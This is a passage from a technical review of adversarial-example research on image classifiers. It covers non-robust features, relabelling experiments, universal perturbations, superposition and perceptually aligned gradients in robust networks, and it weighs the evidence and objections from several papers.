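Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right has a robust accuracy of at most 19% under an ℓ∞ budget of 2η. In a linear version where the weak features are slightly stronger, adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without an attack, which is the accuracy of the first feature alone.

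Ilyas and colleagues gave a general definition of such patterns. A feature is any function *f* that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make that correlation negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ y f(x) \right] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y f(x + \delta) \right] < 0$$

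where Δ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. One can take a robust feature and redefine it on images that never occur in the data, so that a tiny change to a real image reverses it. The new function agrees with the old one on all real images, so it is just as useful, but it is not robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits artificial cases, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. They answer that a classifier trained on those would not have generalised in their experiments. The case for non-robust features therefore rests on the experiments and not on the definition.

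### Training on the attacker's labels

In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into the next one on the list.
3. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the classifier output the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
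5. Train a new classifier on these images and labels alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

Under the fixed rule, every image labelled "deer" is visibly a cat. A classifier that learned from what people can see would label cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
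| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule results are lower but more convincing, because with random targets some of the accuracy can come from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. Random labels are uncorrelated with the feature until the attack moves it towards the assigned class. Since the visible content averages out, a new classifier can use this small shift to learn to tell cats from dogs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random targets it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and better robust features might have given higher accuracy. With the fixed rule it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. This would happen if the robust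 features indicate the wrong class, so they can't explain the 43.7%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the new classifier is only copying the old one. The old classifier agrees with every label in the new training set, and researchers often use such labels to train one network to imitate another, a technique called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new classifier has a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. It can still learn the features the old classifier used, which is what they hypothesize.

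They also offer an explanation for transfer, the tendency of perturbations made against one network to fool others. They trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinary classifiers of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if perturbations transfer because different networks rely on the same faint features.

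### Perturbations that teach nothing

An attack can also succeed without giving a new classifier anything useful to learn. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, *f*, and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. His attack lowers the usual loss on the target label *t* plus a second term:

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

so it searches for an image that *f* assigns to *t* while the ten other networks still assign it to the true class *y*. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

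| Attack | Fools *f* | Fools a newly trained network | New classifier gives the true class | New classifier gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last column shows how often the new classifier followed the visible content of its training images, for example by labelling a cat as a deer. After training on Nakkiran's perturbations, it did so about three quarters of the time. The comparison also weakens the distillation objection, because *f* agrees with nearly all the labels in both training sets, but the new classifier learned much about the true classes only from the PGD images.

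It is less clear that Nakkiran's perturbations contain no predictive patterns. The second term of his objective rewards the attack for keeping the ten other networks confident in the true class, so the perturbations may add faint patterns of the *original* class while exploiting some quirk of *f*. Those patterns would also lead a new classifier to predict the next class on the list.

Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers trained under the fixed rule followed the perturbations more than the visible content. When Nakkiran replicated the experiment with ordinary PGD, he found the same with ℓ2 perturbations (33.2% against 27.3%) but the reverse with ℓ∞, as the table shows. The new classifiers learned from both the perturbations and the visible content.

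Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no fragile patterns to exploit. Its images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds of image perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, including most of the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on nearly every test image. The vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, and stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

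Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results, since they had claimed only that non-robust features cause some adversarial perturbations. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models and that classifiers trained on them do not learn the real classes, which fits the link they had found between transfer and what classifiers can learn from perturbations.

How common each kind is depends on the budget. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. They compared the copies' average class probabilities for the original and the perturbed image, and divided the difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks see a change of class, and a score near 0 means that they hardly notice the perturbation. The table gives the share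 of successful CIFAR-10 perturbations that scored below 0.1, which makes them likely to be bugs of one particular network:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Almost every PGD perturbation made against a standard classifier at the usual budget of 8/255 also affects how other networks classify the image, but at very small budgets most do not. An attack that stops at the smallest successful change should find more bugs than one that uses its full budget, although Crawford and colleagues did not compare the two.

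The score is based on the assumption that a perturbation which affects other networks does so through patterns in the data. Two checks by Crawford and colleagues support this assumption. They first repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. For the second check, they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images slightly, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method went back to the true label 86% of the time.

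Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, also reduces bugs. At a budget of 1/255, their share fell from 64% to 28%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at 0.38, the same as for a standard network, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

### Patterns that only some learners find

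The relabelling experiment shows that a classifier trained with labels can use the patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether methods that learn without labels can use them too. They worked with another kind of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues. Each image is made by changing an unrelated photograph until a classifier's last layer of features responds to it as it does to some training image *x*, then giving the result the label of *x*. The result still looks like the unrelated photograph if the classifier is standard, but looks related to *x* if the classifier is robust.

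Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and the non-robust images with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. They trained a simple linear classifier with labels on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The equivalent scores were 0.854 and 0.823 in earlier tests by Ilyas and colleagues, which used only supervised training.

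Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images so that a classifier associates it with a class. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a planted mark is absent from ordinary test images and so could not have helped the classifiers in the relabelling experiment, which were tested on those images. Filling in patches and removing noise also reward a network for getting large visible structures right, and a pattern too faint to see hardly affects the network's error. The low scores show that the patterns are hard to find without labels, but the patterns may still predict labels, and 0.307 is well above chance (guessing would score about 0.11 if the method reached 90% on ordinary images).

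The transfer experiments are harder to dismiss. Perturbations transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network that had all learned from labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained to match altered copies of the same image. The patterns an attack uses seem to depend more on how a network was trained than on its architecture.

Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on the robust images gives a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that removing fragile patterns from the data could remove the vulnerability. But Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of only 12% with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and conclude that the data are not the only source of the problem. Crawford and colleagues also found that the robustness disappears at larger budgets. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 42% at 3/255 to 2% at 8/255,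 where an adversarially trained network kept 62%.

But Crawford and colleagues draw a different conclusion, because fewer than 10% of successful attacks at 8/255 left other networks unaffected. Most should have done so if the remaining weakness came from bugs. The classifier had apparently learned non-robust features again, from images that were supposed to lack them. The researchers suggest that robust features are themselves built from many fragile ones, so a dataset can't force a network to use a robust feature while ignoring the fragile ones that make it up.

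Medical images also contain such patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five collections of small scans and slides. The new classifiers reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment used random targets, so robust features may account for part of this accuracy.

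In the same study, adversarial training, which discourages use of the fragile patterns, lowered accuracy on tissue slides from 89% to 76%. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the adversarially trained network got 46% right and the standard one 25%. On degraded retinal scans, the figures were 61% and 28%. These patterns might therefore not help a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training data, although the study degraded the images artificially and did not test images from other hospitals.

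### One perturbation for every image

If perturbations carry information about the target class, the ones that look most like that class might be expected to carry the most. Universal perturbations show that this is wrong. An attacker makes one by looking for a single pattern that works on as many images as possible:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ L(x + \delta, t) \right]$$

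A targeted universal perturbation differs from an ordinary targeted attack only in that the same δ must work on all images. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, made such perturbations for ten broad ImageNet classes. With the contrast increased, they show patterns like dog and cat heads, car outlines and mushrooms. Ordinary perturbations of the same ℓ2 size show nothing recognisable.

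Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from each universal perturbation, applied them separately and found that the patches that looked most like the target class fooled the classifier most often. This was not simply because the recognisable patches were stronger, since the weaker ℓ2 patches were scaled up so that all had the same norm. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas ordinary ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

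In the relabelling experiment, however, new classifiers reached only 23.2% after training on universal perturbations, compared with 74.5% for ordinary ones. Guessing gives 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. One likely reason is variety. An ordinary attack can use whichever faint patterns suit the particular image, so thousands of perturbed images contain thousands of different combinations, whereas a universal perturbation repeats one pattern. Whatever the reason, how much a perturbation looks like a class is a poor guide to how much a new classifier can learn from it. (Averaging ordinary perturbations from many networks also brings out recognisable shapes, as Menn and colleagues found.)

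### Overlapping features

The experiments so far suggest that many noise-like perturbations carry information, but they do not explain why that information looks like noise. One proposed explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer represents an image as a list of numbers, its activations, and many researchers treat each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more than *d* features if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because few features are present in any one image.

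If feature *i* is present with strength *a*ᵢ and has the direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, the activations are the sum of all *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. Reading off feature *j* then gives

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the second is interference from other features. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.1. Raising "dog" increases the reading by 0.1, and raising the 50 others adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Five-sixths of the total increase of 0.6 therefore comes from features that may have nothing to do with dogs.

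Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that perturbations look like noise because the attacker slightly changes many features that are related only in that their directions overlap with that of the feature under attack. Traces of so many unrelated features, added together, would not look like anything in particular.

They tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in a toy network that is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network stores more features when the features are rarer. Small perturbations did more damage as the number of stored features per dimension rose, except that the damage dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compared, average interference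 was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier whose weakest points can be calculated. Each input contains some evidence for each of *k* classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through fewer than *k* dimensions. Because the correct label can be recalculated after any change, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the correct label as it was. The ℓ2 perturbation that most raises the score of a target class *t* over the source class *s* is

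$$\delta \propto W^{\top} (\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)$$

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input, and **w**ₜ and **w**ₛ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The attacker therefore also changes the evidence for every other class whose direction overlaps with **w**ₜ − **w**ₛ.

PGD perturbations closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. The close match is unsurprising because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The results without superposition are stronger evidence. When the network had one dimension per class, it learned directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

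Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the data were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When pairs of features tended to occur together, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. This makes the score that Crawford and colleagues use harder to interpret. The score treats an effect on other networks as a sign of predictive patterns, but the effect may also occur because networks that learn from the same data share the same overlaps.

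Adversarial training reduces superposition in these toy networks, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions but multiplied 30 features by 6, to make them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 scaled-down features. At two of those levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

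The result is clean partly because of how he set up the problem. The network only has to reconstruct its input, so there are no classes for a feature to predict, and "non-robust" means faint. With a squared-error loss, losing a faint feature increases the loss about 1/900 as much as losing a strong one. In an image classifier, a fragile pattern can add a lot of accuracy, as the medical images show, so losing it would hurt the network's performance much more.

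### From toy networks to image classifiers

Nobody can yet count the features of a full-size network, so tests of superposition in such networks depend on indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rewrote activations more accurately the more robust the network was, as expected if robust networks pack their features less tightly. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training could also make activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rewrite even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

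They also counted how many dictionary features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, PGD perturbations raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the need for a dictionary by studying only the last layer of image classifiers, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and measured how much each attack raised or lowered the score of every class. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They compared these side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the source and target classes. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was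 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one per class. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

The strongest correlation comes from a CIFAR-10 classifier whose narrow layer had only 2 dimensions. It got 59% of ordinary images right, compared with 89% for the classifier with 10 dimensions. Because this network was unusual, Stevinson and colleagues also trained classifiers without a narrow layer and increased the weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the lightest penalty, the overlap between class directions explained almost none of the side effects. Overlaps in earlier layers may matter more, but the features there have no known labels.

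Superposition concerns directions rather than single neurons, so it can occur even when no neuron responds to several unrelated things. If each neuron in a wide layer represented one concept, an attacker would have less overlap to exploit in that layer. But a ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions, so some class directions must overlap there, whatever the individual neurons represent.

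Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that vulnerability requires it. The classifier in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues is vulnerable without superposition. It reduces all its weak features to a single average, from which it could not recover any one of them, so it doesn't store them in superposition. An attacker can still reverse its answer with an ℓ∞ change of 0.06, because it relies on 10,000 weak features and a change that small is enough to reverse each one.

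## Why do perturbations against robust classifiers resemble the target class?

Attacks on standard classifiers mostly produce perturbations that look like noise. With a large enough perturbation budget, the same attack on a robust classifier adds recognisable features of the target class to the image, such as stripes on a horse when the target is a zebra.

A toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues suggests one reason. In it, the standard classifier's gradient is spread evenly over thousands of weak features, so an attacker who follows it changes nothing that a person could pick out. The adversarially trained classifier's gradient lies only along the one strong feature, so an attacker has to change the feature that actually indicates the class.

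### Turning one class into another

Tsipras and colleagues compared the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on real images, only clipping and rescaling the values for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned because people can recognise the relevant object or class in them. Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a large budget. The attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original pictures, while those on robust networks often produced images that could pass for members of another class.

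Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a way of making images. They trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 perturbations and then solved

$$x^* = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

where *t* is the class they wanted and *x*₀ is the starting image. This is an ordinary targeted PGD attack. The starting image can be a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch. To make a new image from scratch, they started from a blurry random pattern whose colours and layout matched the statistics of the class.

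The quality of the generated images is hard to measure. The Inception Score runs a separate classifier on the images and is higher when its predictions are confident and varied. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so probably make the scoring classifier overconfident. Researchers therefore mostly judge the resemblance by eye.

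### The budgets are far larger than usual

The radius used to make these pictures is many times the radius used in training:

| Experiment (ℓ2) | Training radius | Radius for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, broad ImageNet classes | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, new CIFAR-10 images | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
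| Santurkar and colleagues, new ImageNet images | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, changing a photograph's class | 3.5 | 300 | 86 |

On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 3 changes the coordinates by a root mean square of about 2/255, and one of length 40 by about 26/255. Two images of random pixels at this size are about 158 apart, so a limit of 300 hardly restricts the perturbation.

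At these distances, the usual assumption that the true label stays fixed no longer holds. Tsipras and colleagues note that such large budgets allow an attack to change the true class, which would make it impossible to train against. The pictures therefore do not show a robust classifier's errors at the budgets used to measure robust accuracy, where the changes are faint whatever they contain. The gradient at the original image is better evidence about small perturbations, because it gives the direction of the attack's first step.

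Given the same large budget, an attack on a standard classifier could also make the image look like a dog, but it produces grainy noise instead. The budget alone therefore doesn't explain why perturbations against robust classifiers resemble the target class.

### The same effect without adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the network perturbed images all through training, so the resemblance could be a by-product of that particular method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which protects against small ℓ2 perturbations by averaging the network's outputs over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise:

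$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \left[ f(x + \eta) \right]$$

Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying ImageNet network on noisy images but not on adversarial ones. They then ran a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget of 40, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. The results resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, whereas attacking a standard network produced grain. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so random variation between copies tends to cancel, which may partly explain the resemblance.

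With more noise (σ = 1), the attack tended to produce a single coherent object, while with less (σ = 0.25) it scattered features of the class around the image. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

### Gradients along the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as images, and realistic images make up a tiny part of the space of all such lists. The explanation assumes that realistic images lie on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. At any image on the manifold, some directions run along the surface to other realistic images. The directions at right angles to the surface lead off the manifold.

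Take random noise *u* and let *u*_off be the part of it that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues measure off-manifold robustness by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x) \right)^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( f(x + u) - f(x) \right)^2 \right]}$$

which is small if the output *f* changes mainly in response to realistic changes. They measure the alignment of the gradient by the share of its squared length that points off the manifold. Their first theorem is that the two quantities are equal when the noise is very small. Suppose images have two coordinates and all real images lie along the first axis. A gradient of (3, 4) has 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length off the manifold. If training reduces the second entry to 1, the share falls to 10%.

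The next step concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class for every image. The gradient of its log-probability for class *i* is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x) \, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each term ∇ log *p*(*x* | *j*), called a score, is the direction that makes the image more typical of class *j*. The expression therefore points towards class *i* and away from the average of the classes. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, changing the background affects both scores equally, so the effect cancels. This leaves the part of the image that distinguishes the classes, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They hypothesise that people find a gradient meaningful exactly when it lies along the signal part of the manifold.

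Adversarial training doesn't explicitly involve a manifold, and a penalty on sensitivity applies equally in every direction. But to fit the labels of real images, the classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold. Fitting those labels doesn't require it to respond to changes off the manifold, so sensitivity there can fall without reducing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof.

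This account conflicts with the toy problem in one respect. Tsipras and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal classifier for their toy data is not robust, because it uses the weak features. If real images contain faint patterns that predict the label, as the relabelling experiments suggest, an optimal classifier would use those too, and its gradient would look at least partly like noise. So a gradient can lie along the manifold without looking meaningful to a person. Srinivas and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding noise to the data, since enough noise would hide the faint patterns.

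### Measuring the alignment

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image (here to 128 numbers) and reconstructs it. They trained ResNet-18s to various levels of robustness with several methods, including ℓ2 adversarial training, and perturbed images along the manifold and off it.

With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold. As training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell below sensitivity to changes along the manifold, which stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the classifiers also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply.

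The reversal means less than it may seem to, because the measurements compare perturbations of a fixed size, while there are 2,944 off-manifold dimensions and only 128 along the manifold. A classifier equally sensitive to both kinds of change would still have about 96% of its squared gradient off the manifold. That share would fall to half only if off-manifold sensitivity were about a fifth of on-manifold sensitivity.

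Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with scores estimated by a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the activations they cause in a network. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They call the three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The same rise and fall appeared on a small-image version of ImageNet.

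These comparisons rely on several proxies. The score describes how typical an image is of its class, including its background, so it is not the gradient of an optimal classifier. The researchers also chose the diffusion model's noise level to make the scores look good, but did so before comparing them with any classifier.

Srinivas and colleagues ran a simpler experiment without these stand-ins. They placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter gave no information about the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

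### Does alignment make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, without showing them any adversarial images, and then measured their robustness. Their loss is

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \left( 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x f_t(x), \, g(x, t) \right) \right)$$

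where *f*ₜ is the score for class *t* and *g*(*x*, *t*) is the direction that the gradient should have. The second term is zero when the directions match exactly.

The experiment needs a source for *g*. The simplest choices point from the image towards one fixed training image of class *t*, or towards the average image of that class. The most principled choice uses a diffusion model to estimate

$$\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

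which is the Bayes-optimal gradient again, written more compactly. All the robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Training | Ordinary images | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
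| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The best gradient-trained classifier fell short of adversarial training for the same norm by 5.4 percentage points in ℓ2 and 13.6 in ℓ∞. It was also less accurate on ordinary images. Still, the gain over standard training is large. Misleading gradients that defeat the attack are unlikely to explain it, because one part of AutoAttack (Square Attack) does not use gradients.

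Gradient training did better than adversarial training in some other settings. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it reached 61.0% in ℓ2, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, it reached 66.0%, compared with about 46%. Adversarial training is known to do poorly in both situations, so these comparisons favour gradient training. The baselines are also modest. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection has about twice the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of the best one in the table, though it uses far more resources than a ResNet-18.

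The gradients of class scores can be aligned without the classifier being robust, so Ganz and colleagues' conclusion that aligned gradients imply robustness is false for these gradients if taken literally. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts Srinivas and Fleuret's result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and gives this as a reason to guide image generators with robust classifiers instead. One way to alter the gradients is to add the same number *h*(*x*) to every class score. This leaves the class probabilities for every image and the robust accuracy unchanged, but it changes each score's gradient by ∇*h*(*x*), which could be a picture of anything. Adding *h*(*x*) alone would not produce the gradients that Ganz and colleagues train for, because they train for a different direction for each class.

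Experiments show that training for alignment brings robustness, but it's less clear that the alignment is responsible. The loss used in this training controls the direction of the gradient but not its length. Length also affects robustness, because the longer the gradient, the smaller the perturbation needed to close a given gap between two scores. Other researchers have gained robustness by penalising length alone, and training towards smooth target directions could shorten or smooth the gradients as a side effect.

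The ResNet results give some support to this suspicion. Pointing all gradients for a class towards a single arbitrary photograph achieved 46.6% in ℓ2, which was most of the gain achieved with the diffusion model. But with the vision transformer, the single photograph gave only 15.5% and the diffusion model 61.0%, so the quality of the directions mattered a lot. A useful control would be to train towards directions that are equally smooth but unrelated to the classes.

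Ganz and colleagues also found that a larger λ increased both alignment and robustness, but it would also strengthen any side effects. Adding their term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised its ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%, so alignment training adds a little robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

### Encoders that match images with text

The effect also appears in models without a fixed list of classes. CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar codes. *CLIPAG* (2023) adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder and found that its gradients became perceptually aligned with a given text. Following these gradients produced images from text without a separate generator. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) took up the same approach and noted that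 making the images realistic requires more advanced techniques.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP encoders against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. One of their methods uses no labels or text. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \right\|_2^2$$

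so the new encoder φ learns to give a perturbed image the code that the original encoder gave the clean one. Croce and colleagues then started from a plain grey image and changed it until its code matched that of a chosen photograph. With the robust encoder, the result showed the right content. With the original encoder, it was noise.

Robust training is designed to keep the codes of ordinary images as they were, so the original encoder's codes must already have contained much of the information needed to draw the picture. The training mainly changed how the codes respond to small changes in the pixels, and this largely explains the difference in the pictures.

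The robust encoders also agreed better with people's judgements of which of two images is more like a third. For one architecture, agreement on a standard test rose from 87.2% to between 90.6% and 92.3%, depending on the fine-tuning method. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training suppresses non-robust features, which people do not use.

In face recognition, the same property could be a privacy problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that try to reconstruct a person's face from a trained network. More robust networks generally had gradients with more recognisable structure, and the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

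### Starting from noise

Most of these demonstrations start from a photograph, a sketch or a pattern that already has the colours of the class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random pixels instead. They raised the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class until it passed 90%, using networks with a range of robust accuracies at ℓ∞ 8/255:

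| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 43% | None |
| 60% | Dog, horse |
| 71% | Dog, horse, deer |

By this test, a fairly robust network can still assign unrecognisable images to a class with near certainty. Salvatore and colleagues connect this with the number of dimensions filled by the images that a network classifies confidently. That number was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network and averaged about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The recognisable examples came from the classes with the lowest numbers.

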